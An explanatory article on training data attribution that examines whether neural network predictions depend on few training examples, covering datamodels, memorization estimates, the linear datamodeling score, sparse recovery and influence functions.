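# How few training examples decide a neural network's prediction, and how to find them

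## What it means for a prediction to depend on few training examples

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called parameters. A training algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as correctly labelled photographs or passages of text. This collection, the training set, may hold anywhere from thousands to billions of examples. The finished network consists only of its parameters and contains no record of which examples led it to label a particular photograph a cat.

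Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Engineers use it to find mislabelled or maliciously planted examples and to work out why a model makes a particular mistake. A recurring idea in this literature is that most of the training set hardly matters to any single prediction. In *TRAK*, the paper that introduced one of the standard attribution methods, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) write that each test example depends on only a few training examples, and they build this idea into their method. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis of that method, assumes that only a small subset of the training points "meaningfully affects" the prediction. This idea can mean at least three different things, and a prediction can satisfy one of them and fail the others.

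### The effect of one example

The target is the single input whose prediction someone wants to explain. A classifier gives each class a number, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. If a network gives a photograph of a cat 4.1 for "cat", 3.1 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.0. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) preferred the margin to a record of whether each prediction was right, because that record leaves out the model's confidence.

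The most direct way to measure one example's effect is to delete it, train again from scratch, and measure how far the margin on the target moves. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to the statistics of linear regression, where it was called case deletion diagnostics. Measuring the effect of every example in a training set of n takes n + 1 training runs, which is impractical for a large network. Two networks trained on identical data also differ, because each starts from different random parameters and is trained on the examples in a different random order. This variation, called seed noise, can easily be larger than the effect of one deleted example. Averaging over many models reduces the noise, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating a single leave-one-out effect to within σ takes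 on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the error takes four times the training. From here on, "the margin" after training on some set of examples means the average over many such runs.

Practical methods therefore compute an influence score, a number that estimates how much one training example raises or lowers the output on the target. A score of 0.60 means that the example adds an estimated 0.60 to the margin, so deleting it should cost 0.60. A negative score belongs to an example that pushes the prediction towards a wrong class. (Hammoudeh and Lowd work with the loss, a measure of error that is better when lower, and subtract in the opposite order. Helpful examples come out positive either way.)

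Scores for single examples say nothing yet about groups. To get from one to the other, most methods rely on the additive model: the effect of removing a group equals the sum of its members' scores. If τᵢ is the score of example i, and R is the group removed from the full training set S, then

$$\text{margin}(S \setminus R) \approx \text{margin}(S) - \sum_{i \in R} \tau_i .$$

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) explains that if you give each training example a fixed score and add up the scores to predict the effect of different training sets, each example contributes the same amount regardless of which other examples are present. This is true however sophisticated the method that produced the scores.

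### A toy example

Suppose a training set has ten examples, a to j, and the target's margin is 1.00. An attribution method returns these scores:

| a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The scores sum to 1.20, but the margin is 1.00, so a linear formula for the margin also needs a constant of −0.20. Ilyas and colleagues allow for such a constant in their formula. The constant cancels when we compare two training sets.

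Under the additive model, deleting example a alone leaves a margin of 0.40, so the prediction does not change. Deleting both a and b leaves 1.00 − 1.05 = −0.05, which flips the prediction. No other pair flips it, since the next best, a and c, leaves a margin of 0.10. Example d has the fourth-largest score in absolute value, but it counts against the correct class, so deleting it raises the margin to 1.25.

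### Three measures of sparsity

The simplest measure is the number of non-zero scores. In the toy example all ten scores are non-zero, so by this measure the prediction is not sparse at all. But the count depends a good deal on the method used to estimate the scores, as well as on the network. Ilyas and colleagues fit their scores with a penalty that sets many of them to exactly zero, because they expect that a prediction will not depend on every training example. Other methods give almost every example a tiny non-zero score unless someone applies a cutoff.

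Concentration, the share of the summed absolute scores that comes from the k largest, is less fragile. In the toy example, the absolute scores add up to 1.88, and a, b, c and d account for 1.60 of that, or 85%.

The third measure is the size of the smallest decisive set. A decisive set is a set of training examples whose removal, followed by retraining, changes the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues call the smallest such set the target's data support, and they count an input as misclassified when its expected margin falls below zero. Under the additive model, the smallest set is easy to find by taking the examples with the highest positive scores, in order, until their scores add up to more than the margin. Here that set consists of a and b.

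A few variations on the toy example show how far the measures can drift apart.

| Case | Non-zero scores | Share held by the top four | Smallest decisive set (additive model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten examples, margin 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 85% | 2 |
| The same ten scores, margin 3.00 | 10 of 10 | 85% | none |
| The ten, plus 25,000 examples at +0.01 and 25,000 at −0.01, margin 1.00 | 50,010 of 50,010 | 0.3% | 2 |
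| 100 examples at 0.02 and 49,900 at zero, margin 1.00 | 100 of 50,000 | 4% | 51 |

The second row matters most in practice. The positive scores sum to 1.54, so if the margin is 3.00, the network is still right after every helpful example is deleted. The first two measures use only the scores, whereas a decisive set depends on both the scores and the margin. A confident prediction can therefore depend on few examples by the concentration measure and still not change when all of them are deleted.

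In the third row, influence is spread about as thinly as possible, yet deleting two examples flips the prediction. In the last row, only one example in 500 has any influence, but no small group dominates, and flipping the prediction takes 51 deletions. The only firm link between the measures is the trivial one that if only m scores are non-zero, the top m make up the whole total. This does not determine the share held by the top k when k is smaller than m.

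Sparsity of influence is also different from having sparse or otherwise compressible gradients, the lists of numbers that describe how each parameter should change to fit an example better. Methods such as *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) exploit compressible gradients to save memory.

### When effects do not add up

Everything in that table assumes the additive model, but whether a set is decisive depends on the result of actually retraining the network, and the additive sum can be far from that result.

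Near-duplicates are the plainest case. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked it out exactly for linear regression. Suppose the data contain c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fit at a point depends on that point itself. Removing all the copies has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. With three copies and h = 0.3 the ratio is 21, where the additive model would have it as 3. The reason is intuitive enough: delete one copy and the other two still hold the fit in place. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where removing two examples together does less than removing one of them alone. In the toy example, the additive model has the removal of e and g lowering the margin by a mere 0.13. If e and g were near-copies of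 each other, the true drop could be several times that.

Heidari and colleagues give a starker case that uses groups of training examples instead of single ones. A model answers a question correctly if its training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. Deleting any one group from the full training set doesn't change the answer, so all four leave-one-out effects are exactly zero. But deleting groups 1 and 2 together makes the answer wrong, so they form a decisive set of size two.

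In this example, a group's influence also depends on how it is measured. Each group's average contribution over every possible combination of the other groups is 0.375. Its average contribution over every order in which the groups could be added, called the Shapley value in game theory, is 0.25. Its leave-one-out score is 0. All three are legitimate summaries, and they agree whenever the groups' effects are additive.

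Ranking examples one at a time can miss a member of the most influential set. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) defines joint influence as the amount by which a set's effect exceeds what its members' separate effects would suggest. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that if scores are additive, the most influential set of size M is the M examples with the highest scores. Finding that set takes little computation, but additive scores ignore every interaction between examples.

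How much interactions between training examples matter seems to depend on the task. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, and predicted the results of retraining by adding up the images' estimated individual effects. These predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results. That figure pools many targets and set sizes, and larger sets have larger effects, so it overstates how accurate the predictions are for any one target. Still, it suggests that additivity is not a bad approximation for image classifiers. Heidari and colleagues found more interaction in a model trained on multi-step arithmetic. For the longest problems, additive scores for eight groups of training data left about 22% of the variation in accuracy unexplained at the end of training, and up to 66% earlier.

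### The linear datamodeling score

Someone who has two attribution methods needs a way to tell which is better. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe it as the standard metric. To compute it for one target x, draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, all of the same size, say half of it. Train on each subset, ideally several times, and record the average output f on the target. Then add up the scores of the examples in each subset, and compare the two lists:

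$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, x) = \rho\Big( \big(f(x; S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{m},\ \big(\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big)_{j=1}^{m} \Big)$$

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two lists put the subsets in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. A method's overall LDS is the average over many targets.

Suppose four random halves of the toy set are {a, b, c, d, e}, {a, c, f, g, i}, {b, d, e, h, j} and {d, f, g, h, i}. Their scores sum to 1.18, 0.86, 0.34 and −0.25. If the models retrained on these halves have margins in the same order, the LDS is 1. If the middle two margins are swapped, it is 0.8.

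The LDS measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets. This is useful, but it differs from identifying the few examples that matter most. Suppose the additive model holds exactly for the third row of the table, with its 50,000 small scores. One method gets the scores of a, b, c and d exactly right and gives every other example zero. Another gets all the small scores exactly right and gives those four zero. Across random halves of the training set, the 50,000 small effects together produce about seven times as much variance in the margin as the four large ones. The first method's predictions therefore have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the true margins, and the second's about 0.94. But the first method identifies the decisive pair, while someone who trusted the second would delete e and g, which would lower the margin only to 0.87.

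Random halves also almost never test the removal of a whole decisive set. If the set has 200 members, the chance that a random half of the training set leaves out all 200 is less than one in 10⁶⁰. The LDS also ignores the scale of the scores, because it is a rank correlation. Doubling every score in the toy example leaves the LDS unchanged, but the additive model then predicts that removing example a alone lowers the margin of 1.00 by 1.20, so the predicted decisive set shrinks from two examples to one.

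Hu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the LDS assumes scores add up, which may be false, so a high value may reflect a better match to that assumption rather than better attribution. In the four-group case above, the Shapley values of every pair of groups sum to 0.5, but four of the six pairs give a right answer and two give a wrong one. Because the sums are all the same, the LDS is undefined, even though each Shapley value is exactly correct. A similar problem arises with real data. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which studies image generators, rejects the LDS for its setting because attributes such as eyeglasses appear in over half of the pictures in a common face dataset, and the effect of removing those pictures jumps only once enough are gone.

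Seed noise also lowers the measured LDS. Vary and colleagues show that with R retrainings per subset, the measured correlation equals the noise-free correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to seed noise relative to the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. They estimate a median λ of 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. With five retrainings per subset, a common choice, the measured correlation would be about 77% of the noise-free value for the image classifier and about 98% for BERT. The difference between an LDS of 0.4 on one benchmark and 0.5 on another may therefore be due more to seed noise than to the methods.

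The LDS is still a reasonable metric for what it is meant to measure, but the third measure of sparsity can be tested more directly. The more direct test, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists alongside the LDS, is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and count how many must be removed before the prediction flips.

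## Estimating influence by retraining on random subsets

Deleting one example at a time is wasteful because each training run measures the effect of only one example. If you instead train each model on a random half of the training set, each one leaves out thousands of examples, and you can use the same models to estimate the effect of every training example. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, usually half of it or somewhat more.
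2. Train a new model on that subset alone.
3. Record the model's output on the target, which can be its margin or simply whether it is right.
4. After many repetitions, work out how the outputs depend on which examples were in the subsets. This is a regression problem with one yes-or-no variable per training example.

The first two steps do not involve the target, so one collection of models serves for any number of targets.

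The fourth step can be as simple as comparing two averages. In the toy example, take the four random halves {a, b, c, d, e}, {a, c, f, g, i}, {b, d, e, h, j} and {d, f, g, h, i}. Under the additive model, with its constant of −0.20, their margins are 0.98, 0.66, 0.14 and −0.45. Example a is in the first two halves, whose margins average 0.82, and absent from the other two, whose margins average about −0.16. The difference of 0.98 is an estimate of a's influence, and it is much too high, since a's score is 0.60. Example c is in exactly the same halves as a, so it gets the same estimate, although its score is only 0.30. More subsets pull the two apart. Over all 252 possible halves, the differences are 0.53 for a and 0.20 for c. (They stay a little low because, in a set of ten, leaving out a makes room for another example that helps on average. In a set of 50,000 this hardly matters.)

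### Models with and without each example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this difference of averages, and recorded only whether each model was right. For a training example i and a target x, their estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}(i, x) = \Pr[\text{right on } x \mid i \in S_j] - \Pr[\text{right on } x \mid i \notin S_j],$$

where the probabilities are frequencies across the trained models.

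They wanted to test a theory about memorization. A network has memorized a training example's label if it gets that example right only when the example is in its training set. The memorization score of a training example is computed with the same formula, using the example itself as the target. Feldman had argued earlier that memorization is useful because many kinds of photograph are rare. Some appear only once in the training set, and a network that fails to memorize that one example will misclassify similar photographs later. If he is right, many test images should each have a prediction that depends heavily on a single training image.

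Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet (over a million larger photographs). They trained each model on a random 70% of the training set. This was a compromise, because larger subsets resemble the full training set more closely but leave fewer models trained without any given example. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained with a given example and 1,200 without it, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is at most 0.017. Measuring every leave-one-out effect directly, even to within 0.1, would take millions of training runs.

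Feldman and Zhang counted a training image and a test image as a high-influence pair if both belonged to the same class, the training image's memorization score was at least 0.25, and its estimated influence on the test image was at least 0.15. They chose 0.15 so that repeated runs would select mostly the same pairs. When they ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time, they got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs on each list were also on the other.

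| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in them | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of these were similar-looking pictures from different sources.

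On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. On CIFAR-100, they removed only the training images in high-influence pairs, which is at most 1,015 images out of 50,000. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, a loss of 2.54 points. The 888 test images in the pairs accounted for 2.38 of those points, as accuracy on them fell from 72% to 45%.

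The CIFAR-100 experiment is good evidence that a few predictions depend on one or two training images, since the damage from retraining fell almost entirely on the test images that the scores had identified. But those are only 9% of the test set. For the rest, no training image passes the cutoffs, which is equally consistent with a dependence on fifty images or on fifty thousand. Recording only right and wrong answers also hides changes in the margin. If every model gets a target right, or every model gets it wrong, every training example has an estimated influence of exactly zero on it. Ilyas and colleagues found that their models were either all right or all wrong on over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images.

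Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but the number of training images with a memorization score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, and the images in most of the high-influence pairs it produced did not look alike. Most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, which had been trained on every example.

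### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues recorded margins and replaced the comparison of averages with a regression. For each subset Sⱼ, let zⱼ be a list of ones and zeros, one entry per training example, with a one if the example is in the subset. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts the margin on one target from this list. To find its weights, they used the lasso, which minimizes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i z_{ji} - \text{margin}(S_j)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i| .$$

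The first part is the average squared error of the formula over m trained models. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total size of the weights. A weight becomes exactly zero if it would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, so a higher λ gives more zeros. The weights θᵢ that remain are the influence scores.

They chose λ separately for each target. They held back 50,000 of the trained models and fitted the formula to the rest with each of 100 values of λ, the largest 100 times the smallest. They kept the value whose fit best predicted the margins of the held-back models, then refitted the formula using all of the models.

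For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set. Each network was a small ResNet-9 that trains in 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, so training them all takes about a week on a machine with eight A100s. They then fitted 60,000 datamodels, one for every training and test image. They did the same with 150,000 networks for Functional Map of the World, a set of 21,404 satellite photographs.

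To check the formulas, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves, trained 100 models on each, and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This is weak evidence about the individual weights, because the correlation pools all 10,000 test images. Some images are easier than others, and a formula containing only the constant θ₀ would already capture those differences. But they also show three random targets separately, and the predictions track the actual margins closely for each.

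An appendix has a stricter measure, the rank correlation computed for each target and then averaged over the test set.

| Estimator | Models | Output recorded | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| Lasso | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

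Much of the gap between the correlations of 0.320 and 0.99 is probably seed noise, because the lower figure appears to come from a comparison with single models instead of averages of 100. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues estimated for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, even a perfect formula would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the margins of single models.

Switching from right-or-wrong answers to margins helped more than switching to the lasso. Feldman and Zhang wanted to find the largest influences and didn't need to predict outputs, so this comparison doesn't test how well their method does what they designed it for. The two approaches are also closely related. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with random halves and enough models, the differences of averages become proportional to the weights from ordinary least squares, which is the lasso without its penalty. The last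 step in the table therefore mostly measures what the penalty adds.

The size of the subsets affects which training images get high scores. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. A large random subset always contains plenty of similar photographs, so the margin barely changes from one subset to the next and no single image gets much weight, even if the group as a whole matters a lot. Small subsets sometimes lack most of the group, and the datamodel then spreads the effect over its members. Large subsets work better for an unusual photograph that depends on three or four training images, because small ones leave out so much else at the same time. Small subsets also produce worse classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.0% with the full training set, 89.6% with half of it and 71.6% with a tenth, so a datamodel fitted to tenths explains a much less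 accurate network than one trained on all the data.

Some evidence suggests that scores estimated on one network architecture also apply to others. Feldman and Zhang found that ResNet-50, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet memorized largely the same CIFAR-100 images and had largely the same high-influence pairs, with the biggest differences between networks of different accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels fitted to ResNet-9 to predict how removing training images would affect a ResNet-18, and the predictions still worked, with some loss of accuracy. All five networks are convolutional, so we can't infer much from these results about transformers, the architecture behind language models.

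### Was sparsity found or assumed?

Ilyas and colleagues introduced the penalty before they had any results. They call it a "sparsity prior", meaning an expectation they built into the method. Others have since written about sparsity as though it were a result. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe the finding as showing that the margin is close to "a (sparse) linear expression". Park and colleagues make the stronger claim that each test example depends on only a few training examples.

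Yet Saunshi and colleagues themselves prove that the lasso produces zeros whether or not the true effects are zero. Let p be the share of the training set in each subset, and let τᵢ be the true average effect of example i on the margin over such subsets. With an unlimited number of models, the lasso weight is

$$\theta_i = \mathrm{sign}(\tau_i)\,\max\!\Big(|\tau_i| - \frac{\lambda}{2p(1-p)},\ 0\Big).$$

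Every effect shrinks towards zero by the same amount, and effects smaller than that amount vanish. This operation is called soft thresholding. With random halves, the amount is 2λ. Here is what happens to the ten scores of the toy example, with the margin at 1.00:

| λ | Amount subtracted | Non-zero weights | Smallest decisive set (additive model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 |
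| 0.04 | 0.08 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 | none |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | none |

The network and its training data are the same in every row, so the number of non-zero weights falls from ten to two only because the penalty rises. The penalty also shrinks the large weights that it keeps, which makes the predicted decisive set wrong.

Ilyas and colleagues report the number of non-zero weights for real images only in a plot, which shows the distribution for each subset size. Larger subsets lead to fewer non-zero weights. They attribute this to the effect in the plane example, where larger subsets pick out smaller groups of images. It is also a reason to distrust any single count, since the count changes with subset size even when the training set and network architecture stay the same.

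They do not report how the count changes with the penalty, λ, or the number of models, but the effect of the penalty can be worked out from the formula. For CIFAR-10 test images, they tried values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.01. With random halves, and taking their objective as printed, any image with an average effect below a cutoff somewhere between 0.0002 and 0.02 gets a weight of zero.

The number of models matters because the estimated effects are noisy. Suppose the margin on a target has a standard deviation of 1 across models. With 300,000 models, the standard error of one example's estimated effect is then about 0.004, and among 50,000 images with no effect, the largest estimate would be about 0.015 by chance. A penalty strong enough to remove these chance effects also removes real effects of the same size. Training four times as many models would halve the noise and allow a lower penalty,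 which would probably make more weights non-zero. The number of non-zero weights is therefore better read as the number of effects large enough to detect than as the number that exist.

Weights fitted to 300,000 models with no penalty gave worse predictions than weights fitted to 10,000 models with the best penalty. This shows that the penalty helps, but not that the true effects are sparse. Fitting 50,000 free weights to 300,000 noisy margins adds about 20% to the error that noise alone would cause. Any penalty that shrinks the weights reduces this excess, even if it leaves every weight non-zero.

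In a more informative test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 20 and 2,560 randomly chosen images with zero weight, retrained, and found a negligible change in the margin. If each of those images had raised the margin by 0.001, removing 2,560 would have lowered it by 2.56, which would be easy to detect. So the zero-weight images cannot all raise the margin slightly. They could still have small effects in both directions. If half of them raised the margin by 0.001 and half lowered it by 0.001, removing 2,560 at random would typically change it by only about 0.05.

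So many training images could still have tiny effects that mostly cancel, like the 50,000 small scores in the third case of the earlier table. Even then, researchers may still be able to find a small set of images to delete, and Ilyas and colleagues later used their datamodels to find such sets. The exact zeros are an assumption, but there is fairly good evidence that most CIFAR-10 training images have little effect on any one prediction.

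### Why sparsity saves training runs

An ordinary regression with N unknown weights needs at least N observations, and here each observation is a trained model. If only k of the weights matter, far fewer models can suffice. A counting argument makes this plausible. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 10 examples out of 50,000. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so about 134 answers are enough to identify the right ten. The number of answers needed grows roughly as k log N. A trained model works somewhat like one question, because its output depends on which of the important examples were in its subset. Using random subsets instead of well-chosen ones increases the number of models needed, and so does noise in the outputs.

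Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a method in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They began from the problem that, if all the subsets are one fixed size, nobody can know beforehand which size will reveal an effect. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they planted altered images that made the network misclassify a target. Removing up to half of the training set at random did not change the network's score for the wrong class. The score fell only when the subsets contained between about 10% and 50% of the data.

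They therefore vary the size of the subsets. They first draw an inclusion rate p from a list of values, then include each training example with probability p. The average marginal effect of an example is the average change in the output when it is added to such a subset. If p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, this average is exactly the Shapley value.

To estimate all N effects at once, Lin and colleagues use the lasso with a slight change to the variables. An example that is in the subset counts as 1/p and an absent one as −1/(1−p), up to a common factor. With this coding, the variables are uncorrelated even though p changes from model to model, and the regression weights are proportional to the average marginal effects. If k of the effects are non-zero and the number of models M is not too small, then with high probability the total error of the estimates (the square root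 of the sum of their squared errors) is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{k\log N}{M}} ,$$

where C does not depend on k, N or M. For a fixed error, the number of models grows in proportion to k log N. Doubling the training set from 50,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by only about 6%, whereas halving the error quadruples it. The best earlier method for estimating Shapley values needed on the order of N log log N models.

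Lin and colleagues tested the method by planting k harmful examples and trying to recover them. They set the number of models to c × k × log₂ N, with c between 8 and 48. In several tests, N is the number of data sources (contributing users or web addresses) rather than individual examples. Precision is the share of selected items that were planted, and recall is the share of planted items that were selected.

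| Test | Planted (k) | Total (N) | Models, approx. | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset, subtly altered images | 10 | 4,960 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, images with a red square | 20 | 49,970 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, images with a red square | 50 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwritten characters, users with false labels | 10 | 3,578 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
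| ImageNet, web addresses with watermarked images | 5 | 5,025 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Product reviews, users with planted text | 11 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

For the last two tests, they fine-tuned the full model on each subset instead of training from scratch. This takes less compute, but the starting model was already trained on the examples that the subset leaves out. The high precision is also partly due to an additional procedure that limits false discoveries.

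The saving in models trained is clearest in the second row. With one model for every twenty training images, the method found 59% of the planted images and wrongly flagged few others. The last row shows no saving, because 2,600 models for 1,000 users is more than an ordinary regression strictly requires.

These tests show that the lasso can recover a sparse set when there is one, but not that ordinary predictions are sparse, because Lin and colleagues planted the examples and so knew k in advance. They call sparsity a strong assumption, though they prove similar results when it holds only approximately. They expect it to hold when someone is looking for corrupted data or when the target is unusual, citing Feldman and Zhang among others for the second case. They also applied the method to ordinary ImageNet and CIFAR-10 predictions. On ImageNet, removing the images it selected lowered the model's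 score for the predicted class far more than removing random images did. This confirms that the selected images matter, but doesn't show how many others do too.

If k is large, the saving disappears. With k = 500, N = 50,000 and c = 16, the rule gives about 125,000 models, more than the 50,000 training images. Ilyas and colleagues trained six times as many models as CIFAR-10 has training images, so their results neither depend on the saving nor demonstrate it. Whether k is 10 or 500 matters much more for a language model, where a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

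### When a linear formula fits

Both the lasso and the difference of averages give each example one fixed score. It is surprising that fixed scores work for a neural network, since training makes many thousands of small adjustments, each of which depends on the ones before it. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have little justification for using fixed scores beyond the fact that they work.

Saunshi and colleagues approach the question with harmonic analysis, a way of splitting a function into simple parts. Treat the average output on the target as a function f of which examples are in the training set. Any such function is exactly equal to a constant, plus one term for each example, plus one term for each pair, plus one for each group of three, and so on. Each term has a coefficient. If the terms are defined suitably for random subsets of a given size, they are uncorrelated, so the average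 of f² is simply the sum of the squared coefficients. The best linear formula consists of the constant and the single-example terms. Its average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the terms for two or more examples:

$$\text{residual} = \sum_{|T| \ge 2} \hat f_T^{\,2} .$$

In the earlier example with four groups of training data, the model answers correctly if it has group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Let f be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and include each group with probability one half. The average of f² is then 144/256. The constant term contributes 81/256 and the four single-group terms contribute 36/256 in total, which leaves a residual of 27/256.

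A function is close to linear if small changes in the training set have small effects on it. To make this precise, draw a random training set. Then, for each example, keep its status (in or out) with probability ρ, and otherwise draw the status again. The average product of the outputs on the original and the altered training set is called the noise stability. A term for a group of s examples contributes its squared coefficient times ρˢ, so terms for larger groups fade faster as ρ falls. If the noise stability stays high even for a small ρ, there cannot be much weight on the larger groups. Saunshi and colleagues write h̄(ρ) for the noise stability divided by the average of f², and give the bound

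$$\frac{\text{residual}}{\text{average of } f^2} \le \frac{1 - \bar h(\rho)}{1 - \rho^2} .$$

They expect h̄ to be high because two large random training sets from the same source usually lead to similar networks.

This also gives a test that takes little compute. They can estimate the residual without fitting a datamodel by measuring the noise stability at several values of ρ and fitting a curve. The number of models they need depends on the accuracy they want, not on the size of the training set. They applied the test to 1,000 test images, and for almost half of them the residual was below 10% of the average of f². The fit was best for images that the networks confidently got right or wrong, and much worse for images near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero.

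Both findings are less informative than they look, because the average of f² includes the constant. Suppose the margin on an image averages 5 and varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 1. The average of f² is then 26. Even if the linear terms explained none of the variation, the residual would be only 1/26, or about 4%, and the image would count as a good fit. If the average margin were 0, the same variation would give a residual of 100%. So the fit would look worse near the decision boundary even if the linear terms explained the same share of the variation everywhere. In the four-group case, the residual is 19% of the average of f² but 43% of the variance, and the second figure is the relevant one for predicting the effect of removing data.

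Saunshi and colleagues also offer a reason why margins work better than right-or-wrong answers. Suppose that a target has 100 closely related training images, and that a network gets it right whenever more than 50 of them are in the training set. A random 75% subset contains about 75 of them, so the network is almost always right. Adding or removing one image makes a difference only if exactly 50 of the others are present, which happens about once in 11 million subsets. Each image's influence is therefore practically zero, but removing any 50 of them always makes the network wrong. More generally, they show that a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

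Now suppose that the probability q of a right answer rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as more of the related images are present. The probability still levels off near 1, but its log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), keep rising in a straight line. Each image adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the effects of groups add up exactly. The margin is closely related to the log-odds. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct class and that of the most likely wrong class, so it too can keep growing after the probability levels off.

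This explanation depends on the S-shaped curve, which Saunshi and colleagues chose as a simple model and did not measure in real networks. The explanation does fit the increase in average rank correlation from 0.053 to 0.213 when Ilyas and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong answers with margins.

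## Estimating influence from gradients without repeated retraining

Retraining on random subsets takes thousands of models because it uses only their outputs, without using the training process that produced them. Training is a sequence of calculations, so calculus can estimate how its result would change if one example counted slightly less. This takes one trained network, or a few. The estimate mainly uses the gradient, which here gives the rate at which an output changes as each parameter increases.

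### The influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function decades ago for simple models such as linear regression. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. Let θ now stand for the network's parameters, Lᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and θ̂ for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all n examples. Give example i a little extra weight ε, and the minimum moves at the rate

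$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\hat\theta).$$

∇ means "the gradient of". H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Deleting the example amounts to setting ε to −1/n. If f(x; θ) is the output on the target x, the influence score is therefore

$$\tau_i \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\hat\theta).$$

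The vector −∇Lᵢ is the direction in which example i pushes the parameters, and ∇f is the direction that raises the output. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. H⁻¹ multiplies a push along the first by 0.25 and a push along the second by 4, so the same push moves the second parameter sixteen times as far. The first parameter moves less because changing it would raise the loss on many other examples, an effect Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points.

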